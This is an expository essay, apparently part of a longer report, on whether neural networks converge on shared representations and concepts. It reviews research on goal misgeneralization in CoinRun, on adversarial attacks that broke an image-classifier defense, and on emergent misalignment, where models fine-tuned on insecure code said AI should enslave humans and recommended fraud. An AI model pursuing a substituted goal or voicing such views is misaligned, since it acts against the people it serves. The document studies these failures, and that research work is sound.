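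To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network many times, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with the caption of a bridge. They repeated the comparison for each shuffle, including the search for the highest score, and found the threshold that shuffled scores exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is zero if the real score *s* is below the threshold *τ*, and (*s* − *τ*)/(1 − *τ*) otherwise. A raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

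They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance, which fits one arrangement onto the other and measures the remaining mismatch, fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but found little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement and no agreement on the distances between neighbors.

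This contradicts the original evidence less than it may seem. Huh and colleagues themselves wrote that CKA showed only "a very weak trend" (quoted in Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*). Their 2024 case for convergence relied on neighbor overlap, which survived calibration.

### Neighbors, distances and the overall arrangement

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole arrangement and uses distances. The paper therefore adds a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. In network A, the tree links cat to dog, dog to horse,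 horse to car, and car to bus. Network C's tree has three of these four links but connects the animals to the vehicles through the cat instead of the horse, so the overlap is 0.75.

After calibration, tree overlap generally grew with model capacity, as neighbor overlap did. You and colleagues then required the distances to match as well, weighting each shared link by exp(−|log *d*<sub>1</sub> − log *d*<sub>2</sub>|/*τ*), where *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling, and *τ* is now a tolerance. At *τ* = 1, a link that is twice as long in one network counts half. At *τ* = 0.01, a 1% difference already reduces the weight to 0.37, and at *τ* = 0.0001 to almost zero. As the tolerance shrank, the scores fell and grew less with model size, for neighbors and trees alike. Separately trained networks could hardly meet the strictest setting, so the lower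 scores and slower growth at looser settings are better evidence that networks agree more on relations than on distances.

Shi, Han and colleagues questioned both results in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026). Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. In the pairs of vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the shared links, so tree overlap mostly repeats the evidence from neighbors. Likewise, in the toy networks, all three links that A and C share are nearest-neighbor links, and the one link that joins animals to vehicles differs. Shi and colleagues found more of the other shared links than chance would produce, but could not establish that the number of these links grows with model size.

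They object to how Gröger and colleagues calibrate the highest score over layers. Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.50 and a chance level of 0.10. Another pair varies in many more directions and has a CKA of 0.45, all of it due to chance. The highest real score is 0.50 and the highest shuffled score is about 0.45, so the calibrated score is about 0.09. Calibrating the first pair on its own would give 0.44. If larger models have more layers with high chance levels, calibration lowers their scores more and can hide a real trend.

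For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from the features of single models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, and prepared the features as Huh and colleagues had, the trend with language-model size kept its sign after calibration. Gröger and colleagues' result therefore doesn't rule out that networks converge on the overall arrangement, though this doesn't establish that they do.

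Neighbor overlap also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave*, another 2026 study that Shi and colleagues examine, found that overlap falls sharply on larger sets of inputs if *k* stays the same. Ten neighbors are about 1% of 1,024 pictures but only 0.01% of 100,000. Shi and colleagues found that overlap stayed nearly stable when they increased *k* in proportion. Two models may therefore both place a beagle among the dogs, yet differ in which ten of 100,000 pictures they place closest to it.

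Bangachev and colleagues offer a reason why models would agree more on which objects are neighbors than on the distances between them. They describe each representation as a weighted sum of a few attributes, such as "has fur" or "has wheels", plus noise. An object's attributes are the same for every model, but each model weights them differently. Objects that share many attributes are therefore close together in every good model, at distances that depend on how the model weights the attributes. The attribute structure is a form of composition, so this account fits the explanation that regularities in the data shape what networks learn.

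### Untrained models can be more alike than trained ones

Shuffling corrects for similarity between unrelated representations, but networks can also be similar because they share a design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained versions with random parameters. Neighbor overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435 for the trained ones. With this many problems, the overlap expected by chance is under 1%, so chance can't explain the result.

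An untrained transformer still passes on information about its input, such as which words the input contains, and other untrained transformers probably do so similarly. Usama and Chang conclude that training pushes models apart from a shared starting point, the opposite of what the hypothesis implies.

Comparing trained with untrained models doesn't test whether better models are more alike, so I would draw a narrower conclusion from these numbers on that question.

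The result shows that a raw score means little without an untrained baseline. Shuffling doesn't provide one, because two untrained models' representations of the same sentence are already related. The evidence from pictures and captions is probably safer, since pixels and words have few surface features in common.

*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that training can also make networks more alike, in this case networks that predict what a simulated robot will see next. Each network received its input from a different pretrained image model, whose parameters stayed fixed. After one pass through the data, the networks' neighbor overlap was usually lower than that of the image models. By the tenth pass it had often risen again, especially when the image models were transformers. The network that used a convolutional image model, ResNet18,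 remained much less similar to the others. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to its design, but the network also planned poorly, succeeding in 26% of tests on a pushing task, compared with 90% for the reference network. The hypothesis predicts that weak networks will be less alike, so either its design or its poor performance could explain the difference.

### Agreement about unfamiliar matter

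None of these comparisons used inputs chosen to be unlike the training data. Bangachev and colleagues come closer by comparing common and rare words. Language models and text-embedding models agreed more on frequent words, and the noise in their representations seemed inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the noise. For inputs far outside the training distribution, they expect hardly any agreement.

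Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins on such inputs and found a more complicated result. Some of the models take atomic positions and predict energies and forces, others take molecules as text strings or proteins as sequences, and a few are general language models.

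The familiar inputs were materials from OMat24, a collection that most of the atom-position models had trained on. The lower a model's energy error on these materials, the more its representations resembled those of the best model, UMA Medium. The weak models resembled neither the best model nor each other. Training data affected similarity more than design did here. For example, eSEN models trained on OMat24 were closer to EqV2 models, which have a different design but were trained on the same data, than to eSEN models trained on another collection.

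Rotation symmetry also affected how similar the models' representations were. On small molecules, the representations of Orb V3 models that learned the symmetry through a training penalty closely resembled those of models with the symmetry built in. Orb V3 models trained without the penalty resembled them much less. This supports the explanation, because models that acquired the same symmetry in different ways had similar representations.

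The unfamiliar inputs came from OMol25, a dataset of molecules that are often large and far from their resting shapes. Nearly all the models did poorly on these molecules, yet their representations contained almost the same information. The models now grouped by design instead of training data. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a collapse, in which the representations lack the features needed to describe such molecules and mainly reflect how each type of network processes any input.

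Agreement on close neighbors was lower for the unfamiliar molecules than for the familiar materials, but agreement on the overall arrangement was higher. Networks A and B in the toy example also share a coarse layout but have different neighbors. Bangachev and colleagues' expectation therefore holds for neighbors but not for the overall arrangement.

Some of the collapse may come from the method. Edamadaka and colleagues averaged each model's numbers over all the atoms in a structure, and large organic molecules consist mostly of the same few elements, so their averages may look alike in any model. Some of the unfamiliar molecules may also have combined familiar atomic surroundings in new ways, while others contained surroundings absent from the training data. The study doesn't separate these two groups, and the explanation predicts success only for the first.

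On small molecules from a third collection, QM9, the more accurate models did resemble the best one more closely, even though these molecules were also unfamiliar to most of the atom-position models. The exception was MACE-OFF, which had trained on molecules and was accurate on QM9 but had unusual representations. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it had found a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and they point out that the best Orb V3 models do much better on a broader chemical test. Still, a forecaster who trusted only the models that agree with each other would have rejected one of the most accurate models for QM9.

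### Adding new cities to a learned map

A model can also learn about unfamiliar things through further training. Park studied this with 5,075 real cities and seven geometric tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or deciding whether two line segments cross. The networks received a code for each city and the answers to the tasks, but no coordinates. To solve the tasks, they had to learn something like a map.

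This setup also tests the argument about many tasks. Networks trained on a single task had quite different representations, and the distance task produced the least typical ones. Networks trained on two tasks were much more alike, even when they had no task in common. Their CKA in the middle layers was about 0.85, and adding a third task did not raise it. Park did not correct for chance, but all the networks had the same design, so their chance levels were probably similar. The experiment supports the argument, but it covers only one design and one kind of data, so it can't show whether different designs would also converge.

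Park then took a network that had learned all seven tasks and trained it further on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called Atlantis, using data about them from one task at a time, mixed with the original data. After training on angles, the network could also use the new cities in the other tasks, but after training on distances, it could use them only for distances. Park calls tasks like the distance task "divergent", meaning that networks trained on one of them alone have representations unlike those from other tasks.

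Park trained the network on all 21 pairs of tasks. The pairs that included distance often did worse than the better of their two tasks alone. To find out why, Park fitted a simple formula that reads a city's coordinates from the network's representation, using only the original cities. The formula located the Atlantis cities fairly well if the network had learned them without the distance task, but its errors were nearly ten times larger if distance was one of the tasks. A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed these cities as accurately as any others, so their location in the ocean did not cause the errors.

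All these networks started as copies of one network, with identical representations of the original cities, but ended up with different abilities on the new ones. So two models that represent familiar things alike may differ on something new if they learn it through different tasks. The evidence comes from small networks and a single divergent task, and Park presents it as a correlation without a known mechanism.

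### From similar representations to similar behavior

Similar representations don't guarantee similar answers, even on ordinary test questions. Usama and Chang found that CKA between models averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model's answer forms and 0.274 in the layers after. Pairs of models that gave different answers to a problem had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). CKA was also higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on problems that most models solved (0.830), except in mathematics, where the reverse was true. These last two comparisons used subsets of the 800 problems, and smaller subsets raise the chance level of CKA, so the small differences are weak evidence, but the drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is much harder to explain this way.

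A more direct test is to swap parts between models. Li, Ma and colleagues joined layers from two trained robot networks with a small adapter, trained only the adapter, and checked whether the combined network could still plan. Several pairs of good networks kept most of their performance when joined this way. This shows that one network can use what another encodes, which a similarity score cannot show. However, the adapter contributes to that performance, and the networks were tested in the same environments they had trained in.

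Agreement on familiar inputs is thus a poor basis for forecasting behavior on unfamiliar ones, so researchers have to measure agreement on the kind of input they care about. What the models have in common also matters. The five FourCastNet networks trained without strong cyclones started from different random parameters, yet all predicted storms that were too weak. Generators equivariant to reflections agreed on the wrong handedness for D-peptides. Anyone who knew about the missing cyclones or the shared symmetry could have predicted that the models would make the same mistake.

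Agreement between models with different designs and training data is better evidence that they have learned a real regularity than agreement between similar models. The concepts that different models share could still reflect similarities in how they learn rather than the world. If the regularity is real, a forecast that the models will behave alike on a new input is also some evidence that they will be right, as long as the regularity holds for that input.

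The collapse on OMol25 also matters for anyone who runs several models and treats disagreement among them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. A measure of the overall arrangement of representations could miss the inputs on which all the models lack the relevant features. Agreement on close neighbors did fall for the unfamiliar molecules, so it would have been a better warning.

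## Would an AI's concepts still match ours under pressure?

Networks can share concepts with one another without sharing them with people. When we ask an AI system to avoid harm, we rely on its concept of harm covering the same things as ours. A concept here is an abstraction, a summary that keeps what matters for prediction and drops the rest. If you know something is an apple, you can predict its taste and how it will fall without knowing where its atoms are.

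Two hypotheses explain why different minds might share abstractions. According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the world itself supports certain summaries, and many kinds of mind will find them. The weaker convergent abstraction hypothesis is that similar learners under similar pressures reach similar summaries. Under both, today's AI systems should recognize apples roughly as we do. The hypotheses' predictions differ when a system has other senses or other training, or when someone searches for cases where its concept differs from ours.

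### Summaries that the world supplies

The case for natural abstractions rests on two premises. The first is that distant parts of many systems depend on each other only through a few quantities. For example, two chunks of gas at opposite ends of a container share little beyond their temperature. The second is that any mind that has to predict one part from another with limited memory has a reason to track those quantities and ignore the rest. If both premises hold, different minds should arrive at the same summaries and be able to translate between them.

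Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give this idea a mathematical form. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but does not observe directly. Call it Λ, and let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be two parts of a system. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, the parts are independent, so *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, *X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) · *P*(*X*<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
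- Redundancy: each part alone nearly determines Λ, so *H*(Λ | *X*<sub>1</sub>) and *H*(Λ | *X*<sub>2</sub>) are both at most some small *ε*. *H* is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit.

Suppose we flip a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias, the probability of heads, and split the flips into two halves of 500. The share of heads in either half gives the bias to within about 0.02, the standard error for a nearly fair coin (√(0.25/500) ≈ 0.022). While we don't know the bias, each half helps us predict the other, so 350 heads in the first would lead us to expect about 350 in the second. Once we know the bias is 0.7, the first half adds nothing to our forecast of the second. We group the flips into halves because a single flip gives almost no information about the bias and so fails the redundancy condition.

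The two conditions trade off against each other, and the coin satisfies them only roughly. Suppose the coin is close to fair and we record its bias to the nearest 0.02. Given this record, the head counts of the two halves have a correlation of only about 0.06, but one half gives the right record only about a third of the time. If we round to the nearest 0.1 instead, one half is right about 82% of the time, but the correlation rises to about 0.6 because both halves carry information about where the bias lies within the rounded interval. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate, so the size of the errors matters.

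Many systems have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists for a system of two parts only if the same quantity can be computed from either part, and the parts are independent once we know that quantity. Shared genes could account for much of the correlation between the heights of fathers and sons, but nobody can determine those genes from one man's height.

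### Translating between two minds

Suppose Alice and Bob each model the same system. They divide it into the same two parts, make the same predictions about those parts, and each use a latent that accounts for all the dependence between the parts. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

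The "if" half holds because Bob's latent must contain everything the two parts have in common. That includes Alice's latent, because she can compute it from either part alone. For the "only if" half, Bob may use a complete record of the first part as his latent, because the two parts are independent once the first is known. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if the first part alone determines it. Bob could have recorded the second part instead, so the second part alone must also determine Alice's latent. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

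If Alice thinks of a coin's bias as a probability of 0.6 and Bob thinks of it as odds of 3 to 2, each can translate the other's number. If Bob's latent also includes the coin's color, Alice can still get her number from his latent, but Bob cannot get the color from hers.

Wentworth and Lorell work out one case in which the conditions hold approximately. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same for a second batch of 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first note, roughly the uncertainty in a yes/no guess that is 99.3% certain. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first note on average.

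The guarantee is that a translation exists, but finding it inside a network with billions of parameters is a separate problem. The guarantee also assumes that both agents make the same predictions, and an AI system's predictions will never match a person's exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a forum post, finds that even models with nearly the same predictions need not have matching latents. A commenter doubted that two agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in the way the post's counterexample requires, and the discussion did not settle the question.

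### Summaries that similar learners share

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes the weaker claim, using an analogy from biology. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because all had to swim fast without wasting energy. That shape also depends on having a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid, which hunt in the same water without a backbone, have a very different shape.

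The argument for concepts is similar. Every learner has limited resources and so benefits from compressing what it knows. A precise description of an apple's atoms would take about 10<sup>25</sup> numbers, but its position, speed and a few other quantities are enough for most purposes. Learners with similar data and tasks will therefore tend to find the same compressions, especially if few good ones exist. But which compressions are good may depend on a learner's senses, design or training, much as the shark's shape depends on the backbone.

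This predicts that visiting aliens would have arithmetic, geometry and the idea of a solid object, since they live under the same physics. If they are about our size, they should also have concepts like containers and obstacles. We should expect them to share our concepts of money and promises only if they have studied humans or learned from human data.

Most of the evidence that AI systems converge doesn't favor either hypothesis. The networks that researchers compare have mostly learned from human photographs and writing, through similar training methods, so both hypotheses predict that they would agree. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers would need to study learners that have little in common except the world they learn about, or find concepts that persist through large changes in design and training.

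Agreement between networks also doesn't show what their concepts refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state switches on whenever a system sees a dog, and sometimes when it sees a horse in poor light. The state could mean "dog", with occasional errors, or "dog or horse in poor light", with no errors. A correlation between states and inputs can't distinguish these readings. Neither can a similarity score between two networks, since both might have the same odd category. Landau and Keren suggest examining how the rest of the system uses the state, since that helps determine what it represents.

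Readers of the post questioned whether the two hypotheses differ. One wrote that the convergent evolution of wings and the physical laws that make flight possible are parts of one phenomenon, because wings would not exist without those laws. Another said the difference is how many pressures the learners have to share. On that view, natural abstractions need only the pressures to predict well and to use few resources, which are close to universal. If agreement also requires similar eyes or a similar network design, the natural abstraction hypothesis loses most of its strength.

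I think this second reply makes the dispute testable, one concept at a time. Researchers can change a learner's design or training, keep the world the same, and check whether the concept changes.

### Images that fool classifiers but not people

Image classifiers offer such a test. On ordinary photographs, they mostly agree with people about what is a dog or a cloud. An adversarial image is a photograph altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although people still see the original object. In the standard test, each color value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

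Such small changes can add up. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a 32 by 32 color picture by +1 or −1 and adds the results. If we move every value up or down by 8 at random, the total typically shifts by about 8 × √3,072, or 440. If we choose each direction to match the sign of the multiplier, it shifts by 8 × 3,072, or about 24,600. Real classifiers are more complicated, but an attacker can still calculate which way to move each value, take a small step and repeat. Random noise almost never produces this combination of changes, so a classifier can pass every test with noisy photographs and still be easy to fool.

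These adversarial images count against a simple reading of the table in the first section. An adversarial pattern is an irrelevant change because it leaves the right answer the same, so the explanation predicts that the network will succeed. That prediction assumes the network uses the same features as the true rule. The assumption matters because the sparsity theorem of Aaronson and colleagues gives no guarantee for a rule that depends slightly on every pixel once the pixels have changed.

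Adversarial images that fool one network often fool networks of other designs too, but they fool people far less often. The networks have therefore converged on categories that differ from ours. We would expect this if their agreement came partly from shared training methods, but it is hard to explain if they had all found the same natural summary of the data that people use.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tried to bring a classifier's categories closer to people's. They pointed out that people never learn an object from a single sharp picture, because their eyes move constantly and the object appears at many distances and degrees of blur. Their classifier therefore receives four versions of each picture at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, each with random noise and small random shifts. They also noticed that when an attack fools a network's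 final layer, most earlier layers still represent the original object. So they combined predictions from many layers, using a rule that keeps a few fooled layers from deciding the result.

When an attacker was allowed to make large changes, up to 128 instead of 8, the altered pictures made sense to people. To turn a cloud into a mountain, the attack drew a dark contour and used the cloud's white as snow. It turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes. The same attack on ordinary classifiers produces something closer to noise.

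They also reported that, even without training on attacked pictures, their method kept up to about 72% accuracy under the standard attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. These figures did not hold up when Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained and tested the publicly released version in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They found that its randomness and voting rule hid the directions an attacker needs, so they built their attack against a copy that averaged the votes and used the resulting pictures on the real classifier. Accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

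An earlier version of that evaluation put the accuracy near zero because a bug, found by Stanislav Fort, let the changes grow to as much as 20 times the limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports that a stronger version of the classifier reached a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100, which is still low.

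Fort also observed that some of the remaining errors may not be errors. He showed a lecture audience two pictures altered within the standard limit, with a short list of possible answers. Most people, like the classifier, saw a road where the original was a house and a mountain where the original was the sea. This is suggestive, but he used only two pictures, both tiny, and the list narrowed the choices. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own successful changes were easy to interpret, such as a cat that had become more like a dog, while others were not. They add that an earlier defense also produced meaningful-looking changes but turned out to be easy to fool.

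*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses the multi-resolution classifier as its main example. It concludes that networks trained on internet images converge on human-like concepts of mountains and elephants, but only if their design handles many scales. The re-evaluation weakens this example, since the new design moved the classifier's concepts toward ours without making them match under attack. A defender of natural abstractions could also cite the result as support. Objects keep their identity when they are farther away, so the design may have helped by making the network use a regularity of the world that single sharp pictures did not require it to use.

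### The concept of good

The same questions arise for moral concepts, where a mismatch would matter more. A language model's judgments of whether ordinary acts are kind or cruel mostly match people's. Using its concept of good to choose actions is a different task, because picking the highest-rated actions favors those the model has mistakenly rated too highly.

Suppose an AI system's ratings match people's considered judgment on all but one of a million possible actions, and that one is harmful but gets the highest rating. If we check 1,000 actions at random, we have a 0.1% chance of finding it, but a planner that searches all million and takes the top-rated one will always choose it. Suppose instead that ratings run from 0 to 100 and each is within 1 point of the right value. Then the top-rated action is at most 2 points worse than the best available, however many actions the planner searches.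 The largest error therefore matters far more for a planner than the average error. Fort and Lakshminarayanan make the same distinction for images, between agreement on most cases, which ordinary tests measure, and agreement on all cases, which only an active search can test.

If good is a natural abstraction, its traces should appear throughout human life, in laws, stories and everyday arguments, and any system that predicts people well should contain it. More capable systems should then have more accurate versions of the concept, and those versions should survive changes in training. But the natural-latent theorem would not rule out one bad action in a million, because its error bounds are averages over the situations the agents expect. If good is only a convergent abstraction, we should expect systems to agree with us in familiar situations and disagree more in unfamiliar ones, in ways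 that depend on how each system learned. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises particular concern about strong optimization and additional reinforcement learning.

The post's example is Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic language model whose behavior has led some people to think that training can find a general concept of good. If they are right and the concept is natural, letting such systems take over important decisions becomes safer, and retraining them toward narrower interests might even do harm. If the concept holds only within a narrow range of conditions, the model could be sincere in every conversation so far and still fail once large decisions depend on it. The post leaves open which is true.

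David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, is more optimistic. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* summarizes his view that some AI systems are already close enough to good values that their further reflection and improvement will more likely than not benefit everyone. *Dialogue*, a debate about whether a natural abstraction of good exists, includes the opposing thesis that neither humans nor language models have discovered one. According to this thesis, people reason well only about situations close to their regular experience, and their morals "fail massively" elsewhere. The thesis lists questions that a real discovery should answer, including what an entity with unilateral power over all others should do. A very powerful AI system would face that question, which is far from anyone's regular experience.

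Evolutionary moral psychology gives one reason to doubt that good is natural in the strong sense. It explains human moral instincts as adaptations of an intelligent primate that cooperates in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. This would account for the similarity of moral ideas across human cultures, and it suggests that an intelligent species organized like an ant colony might have quite different ones. But according to a reply in the comments on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a mind without our instincts could still learn our concept of good, just as people understand complete egoism and complete altruism without being either complete egoists or complete altruists.

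I find this reply mostly convincing for language models. They learn from human writing, so they need an accurate model of what people mean by "good", whether or not aliens would invent the same morality. Another commenter, who doubts that the concept is natural in general, allows that it might be natural for predicting humans. But a model can have the concept without being motivated by it, because its motivation depends on the goals that training instills. The reply also doesn't help where human judgments conflict or don't exist. If people have no settled view on what an all-powerful entity should do, human writing contains no answer for a model to learn, and whatever the model concludes will come from its design and training.

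Researchers could look for a mismatch as they do with images, by searching for actions that a system rates highly and that people reject after careful thought. Failing to find any would be weak evidence that the concepts match. The multi-resolution classifier's accuracy under attack dropped from 62% to 11% when someone attacked it more cleverly, even though the classifier hadn't changed. The search is also slower with moral concepts because a person has to judge each candidate, and people's judgments are least reliable on the unusual cases where a mismatch is most likely.

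## Learned goals: from a misplaced coin to broad misbehavior after narrow training

An AI system could share our concept of good and still pursue something else, so forecasting its behavior also requires knowing which goal it learned in training. Training doesn't always determine this, just as the emeralds examined so far don't determine the color of the next one. Several goals can earn the same reward in every training situation but lead to different actions in a new one.

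### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

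This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills on new inputs but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues consider it potentially more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about much worse outcomes than the accidents an incompetent agent can cause.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

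"Reach the coin" and "go right" depend on different features of the picture, but these features always occurred together in training. A preference for simple rules would, if anything, favor "go right", because an agent can follow it without recognizing coins. The sparsity theorem gives no guarantee either, because moving the coin changes how often these features occur together. The table of unfamiliar inputs classifies a moved coin as a broken regularity, so it predicts that the agent may fail, but not which wrong goal it will pursue.

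Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are easier than the intended one, either because they use simpler features or because agents can achieve them more often. One of their games rewarded the agent only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

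In another test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding mazes where it had to pass through the line to get there. The video models that turned blue balls into blue squares also kept color over shape. Because this preference recurs in such different networks, it could help forecasters predict behavior, even though it is unrelated to what the designers wanted.

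The agent's goal can also be hard to identify after training. To find out whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent had a second component, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference. The two components had learned different substitutes for the same intended goal.

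To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities for an agent's path. One averages over agents that each pursue some goal, and the other averages over "devices" that respond to their surroundings by fixed rules. If the reward is low but the path is more probable for an agent than for a device, they call it goal misgeneralization. They tested this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. A path to the goal's former location was roughly 8 million times as probable for an agent as for a device. A path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route was more than ten times as probable for a device as for an agent. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the diagnosis depends on watching what the agent does.

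### A few levels that break the tie

Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior, and moving it in more levels helped further. Another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placed the coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level. The agent then found coins wherever they were in the test levels. As in the toy shop, a few examples can link two groups of data if they are the right ones.

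In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then spread the cheese over larger and larger regions around the corner during training. The agent continued to use location as a guide until the region was quite large. We therefore can't predict that an agent will learn the intended goal just because its training data contain some variation.

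Armstrong and colleagues, who were promoting their company's own method, resolved the ambiguity without any reward in the new levels. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins and produced two candidate goals that agreed on all 100,000 training levels but differed on the new ones. A person then made a single choice between them by looking at two pictures. After practicing toward the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This result isn't directly comparable to the standard agent's, because the standard agent never practiced on levels with moved coins.

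### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In CoinRun, the wrong goal concerned the same game and the same levels. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training on one narrow task changed a language model's behavior on almost every topic. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available coding model, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with a security flaw and did not warn the user.

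According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the models answered questions unrelated to code by writing that AI should enslave humans, recommending violence or fraud as ways to make money fast, and naming Hitler and Stalin among inspiring historical figures. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means that a system acts against human values or intentions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the 20% comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

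Betley and colleagues varied the training data to find the cause.

| Training data | Misaligned answers on unrelated topics |
|---|---|
| Insecure code without a warning, 6,000 examples | Frequent |
| Insecure code without a warning, 500 different examples | Few |
| Secure code for the same requests | None |
| Insecure code that the user requested for educational purposes | None |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the request | Only when the trigger appears |

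The educational version is the most informative. The assistant's replies were identical to those in the main experiment and only the reason for writing the code differed, so the code alone cannot explain the change. This control may not work for every model, though. Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on both datasets and found misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of samples after training on insecure code, and in 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. These rates are low, and a different model judged the answers, but they don't show the expected reduction in misalignment.

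The main effect has appeared in many models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, more so than insecure code did. The matching sets of good advice did not cause misalignment. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much as the standard one.

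In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models, each on 13 datasets, and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior. They left out test items from the same field as the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice didn't count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it. Fine-tuning on the corresponding harmless data had almost no effect. Models with similar overall rates of bad behavior could differ greatly in which kinds they showed.

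### One broad trait or one narrow rule

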